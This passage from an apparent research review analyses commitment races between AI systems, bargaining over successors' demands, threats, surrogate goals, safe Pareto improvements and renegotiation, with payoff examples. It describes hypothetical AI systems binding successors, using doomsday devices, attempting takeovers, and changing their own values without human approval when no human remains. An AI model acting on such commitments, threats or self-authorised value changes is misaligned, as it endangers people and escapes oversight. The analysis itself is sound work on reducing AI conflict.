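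They illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she has to swerve, and −10 in a crash. An ordinary predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and drives straight only if she would respond by swerving. Her best policy therefore seems to be never to swerve, because the predictor will then swerve first.

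But there might also be a "crazy" predictor, who drives straight on whatever Alice's policy is. Call the starting probability of this type *c*:

- never swerve: *c* × (−10) + (1 − *c*) × 0 = −10*c*
- swerve if the predictor goes straight: −1 against either type

Alice should be ready to swerve if *c* is more than one in ten. But suppose the crazy type has never occurred to her, and she has settled on never swerving. She then sees the predictor coming straight at her and realises her oversight. If she is closed-minded, she crashes. If she is open-minded and decides that *c* should have been 20%, she calculates that never swerving was worth −2 and being ready to swerve was worth −1, so she swerves.

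She is still updateless, because she uses the probability that the crazy type should have had at the start, not the much higher one that fits what she has just seen. If she decides that *c* should have been 5%, never swerving was worth −0.5 and is still the better policy, so she drives on even though she can see that she will crash.

Open-mindedness also lets others exploit Alice. If an ordinary predictor knows that she will settle on 20% and swerve, it can drive straight on to give her the idea. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both follow the policy that its revised prior favours and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer that the agent follow the policy, and accept that it will sometimes be exploited. In reply to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* who thought that revoking a commitment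 always gives up value, they say that the agent loses nothing in expectation, because it defers to a later self that is aware of more.

#### What the repair leaves open

The repair wouldn't obviously help the successor that overpays. Its builder had already considered that the coin might be very unfavourable, so discovering that it was would not make the successor aware of a new possibility. The successor could stop paying only if it concluded that 5% had been an unreasonable estimate from the start. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a co-author of the original proposal says that they did mean to allow this second kind of revision, in which an agent reflects on how it ought to set a prior. But Macé and colleagues offer no theory of how to do this, and leave uncertainty about logical facts for later work.

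Demski gives a reason for a builder to want the second kind of revision. Suppose people know exactly what they value but can't tell which of two priors better represents their own beliefs. Suppose also that acting on a mixture of the two would lead to a catastrophe, according to the right one. If a superintelligent AI could find out which prior is right, they would clearly want it to update on the answer. The same holds for an AI that is unsure of the prior it is about to give its successor. Demski doesn't claim to know exactly when an agent should update.

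Soto thinks open-mindedness leaves his trade-off in place, since the agent still has to judge from its present beliefs which commitments are safe to make. A commenter partly disagrees, arguing that an agent can take into account any specific reason to think that staying open-minded will get it punished. Without such a reason, the commenter argues, assuming that open-mindedness does harm would be arbitrary, so the agent may as well stay open-minded.

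However, an open-minded successor might not stay that way. Macé and colleagues list conditions under which it could want to commit permanently to a fixed policy. A fixed policy might require less computation, or the successor might fear that further reflection would give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Other agents might also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. A successor that had to bargain with rivals could therefore give up its open-mindedness when it was most likely to need it.

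## Two AI systems lock their successors into incompatible demands

An AI system whose successor will have to bargain has a reason to fix the successor's demands before it learns what its rivals have done. If two systems do this at about the same time, their successors can end up fighting over something that both systems would rather have shared. This can happen even if both systems are only trying to get a good deal for the people they work for.

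### Why an agent would commit before looking

In Chicken, the game between two drivers on a collision course, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can then only swerve or crash, and so swerves. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AI systems could face the same temptation. His concern is "consequentialists", agents that consider only the expected results of their actions and ignore how their options came about. Such agents are bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever they expect resisting to turn out worse, even if the other side created the situation on purpose. Worries about reputation usually discourage giving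 in, since a child who hands over lunch money once will probably have to do it again, but they may not be enough when the stakes are high enough.

Among agents like these, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Each therefore wants to bind itself before it learns of the others' commitments, because it knows it will adapt to whatever it learns. An agent can be first in this sense even if it commits later in time, as long as the other agent finds out about its commitment, perhaps by predicting it, while still free to choose.

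*The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

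Both solutions are respectable rules for dividing things fairly. Nash's rule picks the split that makes the product of the two parties' gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. The two rules often agree, but suppose that systems A and B are dividing 90 data centres, that neither gets any without a deal, and that B has no use for more than 45:

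- Nash: 45 each, because 45 × 45 = 2,025 is the largest possible product
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: 60 for A and 30 for B, which is two thirds of the most each could use

If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A demands 60 and B demands 45. B treats any demand by A above 45 as bullying, and A treats any demand by B above 30 the same way. Each then punishes the other for a demand the other considers modest, although both adopted their policies purely for defence.

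Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI system that sees this coming may fail to choose a better commitment, because the race pushes agents to commit much sooner than they otherwise would, possibly before they are wise enough to choose well. People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but he argues that a program that can rewrite its own code can bind itself far more firmly than people can. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to make the threat binding. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't enforce it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to deserve much more thought.

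### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gave a simpler example in a research agenda of April 2026. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some contested resource. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers the conflict, and their successors then demand a total of 120% of the resource.

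The example comes without payoffs, but some illustrative ones show why a sensible system might take the risk. Suppose that a system that waits will accept the remaining 40% if it finds that its rival has locked in 60%, and that the successors destroy the whole resource if both systems lock:

| | The other system waits | The other system locks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50% | 40% |
| Lock | 60% | 0% |

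Call the probability that the other system locks *p*:

- lock: (1 − *p*) × 60 + *p* × 0 = 60 − 60*p*
- wait: (1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × 40 = 50 − 10*p*

Locking is better when 60 − 60*p* is greater than 50 − 10*p*, which is when *p*, the probability that the rival locks, is below 1/5. A system therefore gains most from locking when it is confident that its rival won't, so an even split is unstable even if both systems would be content with it.

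Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. In two of the equilibria here, one system always locks and the other always waits. These waste nothing, but the two systems have no obvious way to settle which should wait. In the only equilibrium where both systems follow the same strategy, each locks with probability 1/5. Both then wait 64% of the time, exactly one locks 32% of the time, and both lock 4% of the time. On average, each gets 48% of the resource, compared with 50% if both always waited.

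That is a small loss, but it grows quickly with the size of the demand. If both systems can lock in only the demand shown, and a system that waits accepts whatever is left, the same calculation gives:

| Demand | Chance that each system locks | Chance that both lock | Share each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 4% | 48% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 32% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 18% |

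A more destructive conflict has the opposite effect, because it deters both systems from locking in the demand. If a clash over the 60% demand also made each system lose something worth half the resource, each would lock in the demand 10% of the time, both would do so 1% of the time, and each would expect 49% of the resource.

These figures describe the incentive and are not a forecast. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, doubts that AI systems would reach an equilibrium, because each would need an accurate idea of the other's strategy, and the race discourages them from finding out. A rival's past behaviour may not help much, since it probably involved lower stakes and different beliefs. The result is very sensitive to errors in each system's estimate of the other. If each thinks the other has a 10% chance of locking, each values locking at 54% and waiting at 49%, so both lock and get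 nothing. If each puts the chance at 30%, locking is worth 42% and waiting 47%, so both wait and get half.

Once both systems have locked in their successors' demands, each would prefer to withdraw its demand if the other did too. But if they have already handed over control, they can no longer do so, and their successors have no preference for withdrawing.

### Revocable and conditional commitments

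A cautious designer could add an escape clause, so that the successor demands 60% but drops the demand if it verifies that the other side has made an incompatible one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this may not help because a rival that knows about the clause can exploit it by making a high demand, so each system has a reason to leave the clause out.

With the payoffs above, the systems can still race to commit, now by leaving out the revocation clause. Suppose that two revocable demands lead to an even split, and that a revocable demand gives way to a firm one. A system then gets 50% if both demands are revocable, 60% if only its own is firm, 40% if only the other's is firm, and nothing if both are firm. These are the same four payoffs as before, so leaving out the clause gives a system a higher expected share whenever the other system has less than a one in five chance of leaving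 it out.

Looking at the other side's commitment before making one's own can backfire in a similar way. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems, Alice and Bob, and a trusted server on which Alice has registered the program that will bargain for her. Bob could read the program and then make a compatible demand. But if Bob looks, he is probably planning to adapt, so Alice gains by writing her program to demand more whenever he has looked. Even if she can't write such a rule, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he visits. Bob may therefore choose not to look and risk conflict, because he expects a worse deal if he looks.

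Other conditional commitments work well in some problems. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, a 2025 paper on commitment games, notes that no one-sided commitment produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation becomes stable if both players commit to cooperating on condition that the other does. Agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) can also use this method, since each program reads the other.

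Such commitments can be difficult in practice because they can require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Early programs of this kind also cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls brittle. The same review notes that language models have both cooperated and deceived in games where they can read each other's programs.

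A deeper difficulty, which DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), is that bargainers disagree about which of several good outcomes to choose, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to reach it. A program that accepts 50% if the other does too will reach a deal only with a program that also accepts 50%.

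Conditional commitments can also be aggressive. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), also by DiGiovanni, gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not avoid the problem either. If two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken.

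### A compulsory waiting period

A protocol nicknamed "Boomerang" would give drivers in Chicken a last chance to catch the steering wheel. Agents would register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain network or an international body. No commitment would bind anyone until a fixed waiting period had passed, and its maker could withdraw it before then. Three further rules are meant to stop a new race from starting during the waiting period:

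- Before the period ends, each agent submits its final decision in a sealed form that it can't alter, and it reveals the decision afterwards.
- Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent can't make its commitment credible ahead of time by announcing that it will stand by it.
- An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment came later.

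In an example with a one-minute waiting period, Alice commits to driving straight one second into the game. Bob hasn't noticed and does the same a second later. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob has nearly a minute to notice the conflict, and he submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice stands by her commitment. She does, so he swerves.

In the 60% example, the system that registered second would probably withdraw and accept 40%. This would remove most of the danger of a double lock, but it would reward the faster system. A further rule allows an earlier commitment to depend on a later one, so the parties can improve on a hasty result. In the worked example, Alice would get 10 from driving straight while Bob would lose 20 by swerving. Bob instead offers a deal in which both stop, he publicly calls her the tougher driver, and he pays her 1. She then gets 11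 and he loses only 1.

Bob could still refuse to withdraw, hoping that Alice would back down. He might also want a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a reliable third party to seal and submit it, since nobody else could then prove that they knew what was inside.

The hardest requirement to meet is that agents must not be able to make equally credible commitments outside the protocol. An AI system makes such a commitment when it builds a stubborn successor and hands control to it. For the protocol to work, the authority would have to control when successors take over, or at least persuade everyone else to penalise systems that bypass it. A system that already had an advantage would have little reason to join, so the protocol would be easier to introduce before anyone knew who would be ahead.

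A weaker version is practical for today's commercial agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent get explicit approval from the person or organisation it represents before making irreversible or high-value commitments. It also recommends cancellation periods, with named arbitrators, so that the parties can contest or undo a bad agreement, though only as fast as people can act. These measures suit companies that share a legal system, but they would do much less for two AI systems that answered to no common authority, or whose successors had begun to fight before anyone reviewed the demand.

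### Would a superintelligence solve the problem?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. He would follow Arbital's suggested rule for the ultimatum game, which is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them.

This would end the race in the 60% example if both systems followed the rule and knew that the other did. A system that locked alone would average just under 50% instead of 60%, so locking would be worse than waiting, whatever the value of *p*. If a rival locked anyway, the rule would lower the waiting system's average from 40% to about 33%, because one time in six it would refuse and both would get nothing.

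DiGiovanni objects that the rule works only if the other side chooses its demand in response to the rule. A fair-minded agent avoids adjusting its policy to its opponent's to avoid exploitation, and it can't rule out that its opponent does the same. The opponent may have locked in a high demand without considering the agent's policy, because it expected most agents to give in.

#### Whether agents would converge on one rule

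Fair demands might still prevail if all highly capable agents reasoned alike, since each could then expect the others to reach the same answer. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they would reason alike. AI systems may face high-stakes bargaining well before their reasoning is good enough to converge. Two agents that accept the same decision theory can still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different computational shortcuts. No way of bargaining is best against every opponent, so agents that have faced different opponents, or expect to face different ones, could reasonably learn different methods.

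He nevertheless expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are usually safer than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. But he argues that we can't be confident that every AI system, including one with unusual goals, will find the safer course worth taking.

#### An optimistic argument and its withdrawal

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) began from the premise that an agent has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, but can think for as long as it likes before looking. Two artificial superintelligences (ASIs) should therefore be able to choose demands that nearly match, and they can limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly.

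Suppose both systems commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both start with 50% and lose 1 point, which leaves 49%. That is 2 points short of the target, so each destroys another point of the other's share. This increases both shortfalls, and the punishments continue in ever smaller steps until each side has 47%. The overlapping demands have reduced each share by 3 points instead of destroying the whole pie.

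Under the same rule, two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%. But reducing the damage from a clash also makes locking more attractive. If the earlier payoff of 0% is replaced with 20%, locking is the better choice whenever *p* is below 1/3. At the symmetric equilibrium, both systems lock about 11% of the time, up from 4%, and each expects to get about 46.7%, down from 48%. Limiting the damage therefore helps only if it doesn't encourage larger or more frequent demands.

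DiGiovanni has a similar worry about another of Yudkowsky's suggestions, in which two sides that disagree make counteroffers, each a little worse for both, until they agree. An AI system might refuse to take part because it expected its rival to open with a higher demand once there was no risk of a very damaging conflict.

The optimistic argument's author first gave it a 75% chance of working, but reported a possibly fatal flaw three days later. Suppose an agent generally refuses ultimatums but makes an exception for opponents that couldn't foresee the exception when they issued one. The exception seems harmless, because it can't have encouraged those opponents. But if many agents reason this way, an agent that issues an ultimatum before thinking things through will do well, which makes haste an advantage again. The author has since disowned the essay, except for the idea that overlapping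 demands need not be ruinous.

#### Kokotajlo's later view

In a later reply to readers of *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo suggests that perhaps no simple algorithm like CDT, evidential decision theory (EDT) or UDT would do well in a world where many different agents learn about one another and modify themselves over a long period. Most people might do better there than the best such algorithm, though he still hopes this is false.

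He therefore proposes studying other kinds of decision-maker. One is an idealised version of a wise person with good tools and time to think. Another is an ordinary agent with an added rule against being exploited, a rule it could refine through reflection. An AI system could also postpone thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had a better theory of bargaining. This would let it keep learning without becoming easier to coerce, as long as it could tell in advance which thoughts to postpone.

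Kokotajlo is optimistic overall. He expects AI systems worthy of being called rational to handle these problems better than people do, and people have built societies that mostly work. But an AI system that learned its bargaining habits from people, or deferred to them, might do no better than they do, and human habits may be a poor guide to threats unlike any in history. A designer who built a naive consequentialist could get an even worse result. The dispute is therefore more about whether an earlier, less capable system would already have made the commitment than about whether a mature superintelligence could avoid locking in incompatible demands.

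### When the danger would be real

The 60% example depends on two systems that can seriously hurt each other. If one is much stronger, the outcome is settled before either locks. Suppose the stronger system would win a fight and still keep 45% of the resource. If the weaker system waits, the stronger one gets 60% by locking instead of 50%. If the weaker system locks, the stronger one gets 45% by locking instead of 40%. It therefore locks in either case. The weaker system can work this out, so it accepts 40%. The outcome may be unfair, but it avoids a fight. With these payoffs, the danger exists only if each side would get less from fighting than from giving in.

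It is unclear whether there will be such a balance. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, examines whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several will, by cooperating or competing. Milder versions of the 60% example could arise before this is settled. AI systems could soon bargain over legal settlements or shares of computing power, and two companies might disagree about what to teach a successor they train jointly. Courts or managers could still intervene in these cases, so an incompatible demand would usually waste money and time but do no permanent damage.

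The other requirement is that the systems can verify each other's commitments. If a rival can't check that a demand is locked, it has little reason to give way, so locking the demand risks conflict without the bargaining advantage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that AI agents will receive little trust by default, because they can deceive and their owners can easily create or delete them. The report also warns that tools for making commitments credible can be used for aggression as well as cooperation.

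Such tools are improving. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a way to bind an AI agent without inspecting or trusting it. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through approved tools. Each time it uses one, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

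In their example, a family's contract with a travel agency's agent caps spending at €2,000 and allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating at first and later gets a 5, so the agent can't produce a valid proof and the booking fails. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold regardless of the agent's goals, provided that the Airlock isolates the agent properly and the tool descriptions are accurate.

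The system covers one agent under one contract, and both sides have agreed to the travel contract. But a company can also use a contract to bind its own agent. It could presumably add a clause that forbids the agent to accept less than 60%, and let rivals check that the clause is in force. This would be a credible one-sided demand of the kind that starts a commitment race, although it would bind only what the agent did through the Airlock.

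Faster verification would reduce the danger that such clauses create. Suppose that two systems each lock in a demand at a random moment during the same 100 days. If verification takes five days, the chance that both lock in their demands before either can verify the other's is nearly 10%. If it takes an hour, the chance is about one in 1,200. In a race, however, the moments are less random because both systems have an incentive to act at the first opportunity.

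Developers could avoid the problem by forbidding their AI systems to bind successors, but they would lose useful agreements too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes deals that work best while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China, for instance, might agree to share some future resources while each still feared that the other would dominate. A narrower rule could allow joint agreements and forbid only one-sided demands. But a developer that adopted even this rule alone would be at a disadvantage, because a rival that learned of it could lock in a demand for 60% without fear of a clash.

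## Threats against a successor, and safeguards that early choices can rule out

Someone who makes a threat promises to do harm that they would otherwise have no interest in doing, unless the other side gives them what they want. An AI system that builds a successor also determines how the successor will respond to threats, whether or not it means to. Giving in will attract threats, but a successor that never does so may suffer the harm. Researchers have proposed ways to make failed threats much less destructive without first deciding how often to give in. But an early AI system or its developers can prevent every later system from using these safeguards.

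### Giving in and refusing

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a businessman, Bob, who leaves some of his decisions to an AI agent. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about his business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. To see when the threat pays, suppose that Bob's withdrawal would be worth $300 to Alice and cost him $500, and that the advertising would cost him $800. Call the probability that the agent gives in *g*:

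- make the threat: *g* × $300 − (1 − *g*) × $100 = *g* × $400 − $100
- make no threat: $0

The threat is worth making if *g* is above 25%. Alice earns $60 per threat on average from an agent that gives in 40% of the time, so she has reason to threaten it again, and so does anyone else in her position.

An agent that never gives in removes this incentive, but only if Alice knows its policy and believes it. She may misjudge the agent, or bind herself to the threat before she learns how it will respond, like the systems that lock in demands for 60%. She may also carry out a threat that has failed so that her next target takes her seriously. Bob then loses $800 instead of the $500 he would have lost by giving in, and Alice loses $100. If an agent that always gives in is threatened every time, an agent that refuses loses less on average as long as fewer than 62.5% of possible threateners carry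 out their threats anyway. That risk might be acceptable when the threat involves advertising, but much less so when the threat is a war.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who leave a strategic decision to representatives, such as AI systems. Before the representatives act, the people can jointly tell them to ignore some of their options or to value the outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if they guarantee everyone a result at least as good as the original instructions would have produced. It is "safe" because nobody has to estimate how the representatives would have behaved.

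DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties about to fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Each would keep the same chance of getting the territory and avoid the losses from fighting.

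An ordinary compromise often fails this test. In Chicken, the two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither sees the coin toss as an improvement. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this, even if it isn't true. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct a deal that avoids the disagreement:

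| | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The extra value comes from an option that one driver would never normally choose. By conceding, this driver gets 0 and gives the other 8, which is a larger total than any outcome in the original game. The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving. Unless both write "dare", the driver with the extra option concedes and they divide the 8 as in the table. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. The lottery is worth −2 to each on average.

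Keeping a real chance of a crash stops the deal from encouraging recklessness. Every payoff under the deal is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same strategic choice as before. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each dares one time in six with or without the deal, but the deal raises each driver's average payoff from about 2.67 to 3.83. If the deal had only made the crash milder, changing its payoff from −9 to −2, each would dare 40% of the time and the average would fall to 2.2.

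The guarantee assumes that players ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing players to pay each other makes SPIs considerably more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell outsiders a contract whose value depends on the result, an SPI exists in nearly every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

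### A surrogate goal

The idea of an SPI grew out of surrogate goals, an earlier proposal for dealing with threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives to a successor so that threats are aimed at that goal instead of at what the successor's maker values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares a surrogate goal to a "honeypot", a decoy that computer security experts set up for attackers.

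Bob could tell his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping $100 of negative advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money. This threat costs her the same to carry out and works just as often, but it does Bob no harm if it fails. With the figures above, his average loss per threat is:

| How often the agent gives in | Alice threatens advertising | Alice threatens to burn money |
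|---|---|---|
| Always | $500 | $500 |
| 40% of the time | $680 | $200 |
| Never | $800 | $0 |

The surrogate goal helps Bob whenever a threat fails, and he doesn't need to know how often it is best to give in. Alice loses nothing, since a threat against an agent that gives in 40% of the time is still worth $60 to her.

But if both threats are worth $60, Alice has no reason to switch. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that the successor care slightly more about the surrogate goal. If the agent treated $95 of burnt money like $100 of advertising, the new threat would be worth $63 to her. Bob could instead make his agent less willing to give in to advertising threats. However, if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, this change would affect how his agent responds to threats that could really hurt him.

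The right margin is hard to choose when the two sides know different things. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles. Suppose Bob isn't sure how Alice compares the two threats, so he has his agent treat just $50 of burnt money like $100 of advertising. If the agent gives in 20% of the time, the advertising threat would lose Alice $20 on average, but the burnt-money threat gains her $20. Bob's generous margin leads her to make a threat she wouldn't otherwise have made, which costs him $100 on average. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) finds the same drawback in a bargaining model, where a surrogate goal that is more attractive to threaten than the original one weakens the target's position.

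#### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threat might be to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas. A model that had adopted the surrogate goal would give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary threat, and would ignore the pointless one.

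In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had rarely read about pointless threats, because people usually threaten things that matter to somebody. The researchers had to add instructions to correct both tendencies before they could test the surrogate goal. A successor that gave in to pointless threats would be easy to exploit, because anyone could coerce it without finding out what it valued.

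Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three separate prompts. With these prompts, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version without being told that the original threat was harmless. A variant with a specially trained rewriting step also did well.

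The three-prompt procedure had the fewest side effects. An unwanted side effect would be, for instance, a model with this surrogate goal starting to campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without any threat, the procedure changed the models' decisions by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

These results show the behaviour is feasible in simple cases, even with models from 2023 and 2024 that are far weaker than today's. But the models could only give in or refuse. A real target might also respond with advertising of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. The experiment also didn't test whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real. The three-prompt procedure is ordinary software around the model, so Bob could switch it off, and Alice might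 reasonably worry that he would.

### Renegotiation

Agents can also leave a threat as it is and agree on a less destructive outcome if it fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems, A and B, that are bargaining over which values to give a successor. Each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands 50% of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. A refuses, so the device destroys everything, including B's own share.

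Each system could instead submit a renegotiation program, which contains its original program and works as follows:

1. If the other side's program doesn't renegotiate, follow the original program.
2. If it does, make the same demand as before.
3. If the demands are incompatible, propose that both sides attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. If the other side proposes the same, do that; otherwise, follow the original program.

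A still demands 50%, B still demands 80%, and neither gives way, so they fight for control. This is bad for both, but better than the doomsday device. In a more ambitious version, they would simulate the war and abide by the result. The loser would have to accept defeat without having fought, so each side would need strong evidence that the other was committed to doing so.

A considerable advantage of renegotiation is that the two systems don't have to agree on what a fair share would be.

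### How early choices can rule out these safeguards

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. One reason for doubt is that an agent that is good at getting results from its surroundings may not be good at avoiding destructive conflict. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld points out that every agent in a bad equilibrium can be responding perfectly to the others. Training that rewards good responses could therefore produce very capable agents that still end up in a bad equilibrium. Even a successor that understood the problem could use an SPI only if earlier decisions had left it free to do so.

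#### Crude commitments made in haste

Suppose that B, afraid of being too slow, had connected its doomsday device to an automatic trigger that fired whenever a rival refused its demand. B's successor might later see that both sides would prefer an ordinary fight, but it could no longer offer one. B could have made the same demand and threat while leaving room for renegotiation, but it lost that option by committing before anyone had thought of it.

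A successor would be in the same position if it were bound never to change its response to a threat, or never to bargain again after a refusal. A well-meaning designer could easily adopt such a rule because it looks like sensible protection against manipulation.

#### Demands fixed before the surrogate goal

The order of decisions can matter even if nothing formally prevents an agent from adopting a surrogate goal. If Bob's agent adopts the surrogate goal first and then decides how often to give in, it will already really want to stop Alice from burning money when it decides. Refusing would be as risky for it as refusing the original threat would have been, so it has no reason to refuse more often.

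Now suppose Bob fixes the agent's policy first, knowing he will add the surrogate goal afterwards. He expects to lose nothing when a threat fails, so he instructs the agent never to give in. Alice used to gain $60 per threat on average and now gains nothing. If she foresees this, she has no reason to aim her threats at the surrogate goal, and she may commit to the advertising instead.

Oesterheld worries about less deliberate versions of the same mistake. If someone plans to hand their affairs over in 20 years to an AI with a surrogate goal, the plan could influence many of their decisions before then, including how they train their other AI systems. By the time they adopted the surrogate goal, they might already have bargained too aggressively for others to accept it.

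#### A rule that requires human approval

Developers have good reasons to forbid an AI system to change its own values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines that a war between AI systems wipes out humanity. Under such a rule, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if it needed one in later conflicts, because no human would be left to approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

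The rule might block less than the example suggests, because renegotiation doesn't require new values. The Center also notes that an agent can get the effect of a surrogate goal by responding to harmless threats as it would to harmful ones, without broadly changing its preferences. But a change of values might be easier for others to verify, in which case the rule would remove the most believable option. The exception is also risky, because the system would have to judge for itself that no human was left to consult and that the change really was a surrogate goal. Developers could reduce this risk by approving particular surrogate goals in advance.

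### When each agent would agree

An SPI leaves every party better off if all use it, but an agent may still fear that others will exploit its willingness to join. DiGiovanni and colleagues study games in which the players submit programs that can read one another. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well if it chooses to renegotiate.

#### Beliefs about those who refuse

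Suppose A is considering turning its original program into a renegotiation program. If B's program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different alternative, A's program follows its original instructions. If the proposals match, A gets an outcome at least as good as the original. A therefore risks nothing, provided that whenever the programs don't reach an agreement, B's program responds to A's new program exactly as it would have responded to the old one.

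A has to believe that B won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible, because A's program does nothing to B that the original wouldn't have done. But the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how the belief could be wrong. An agent that fears manipulation may avoid detailed information about its rivals and rely instead on a crude fact, such as whether a rival uses SPIs. It might assume that SPI users give in easily and demand more from all of them.

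The proof also assumes that the players choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing a commitment first. The Center says the main argument seems to hold without this assumption, but it hasn't checked this precisely. If moving second weakened the incentive to agree, a developer could lose the chance of an SPI by waiting too long.

#### Verifying what an agent would have done

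A must be able to check that B would have demanded 80% even if A had refused to renegotiate. A can't learn this from B's actual demand. In the model, A learns it by reading B's program, but nobody can yet read a neural network that precisely.

Surrogate goals may be easier to check. If B gives its successor a surrogate goal and hands over full control, A might need to verify only that the successor has the goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as an open question. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores building SPIs from commitments that others can verify after the event.

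#### Demands that don't rise because the scheme exists

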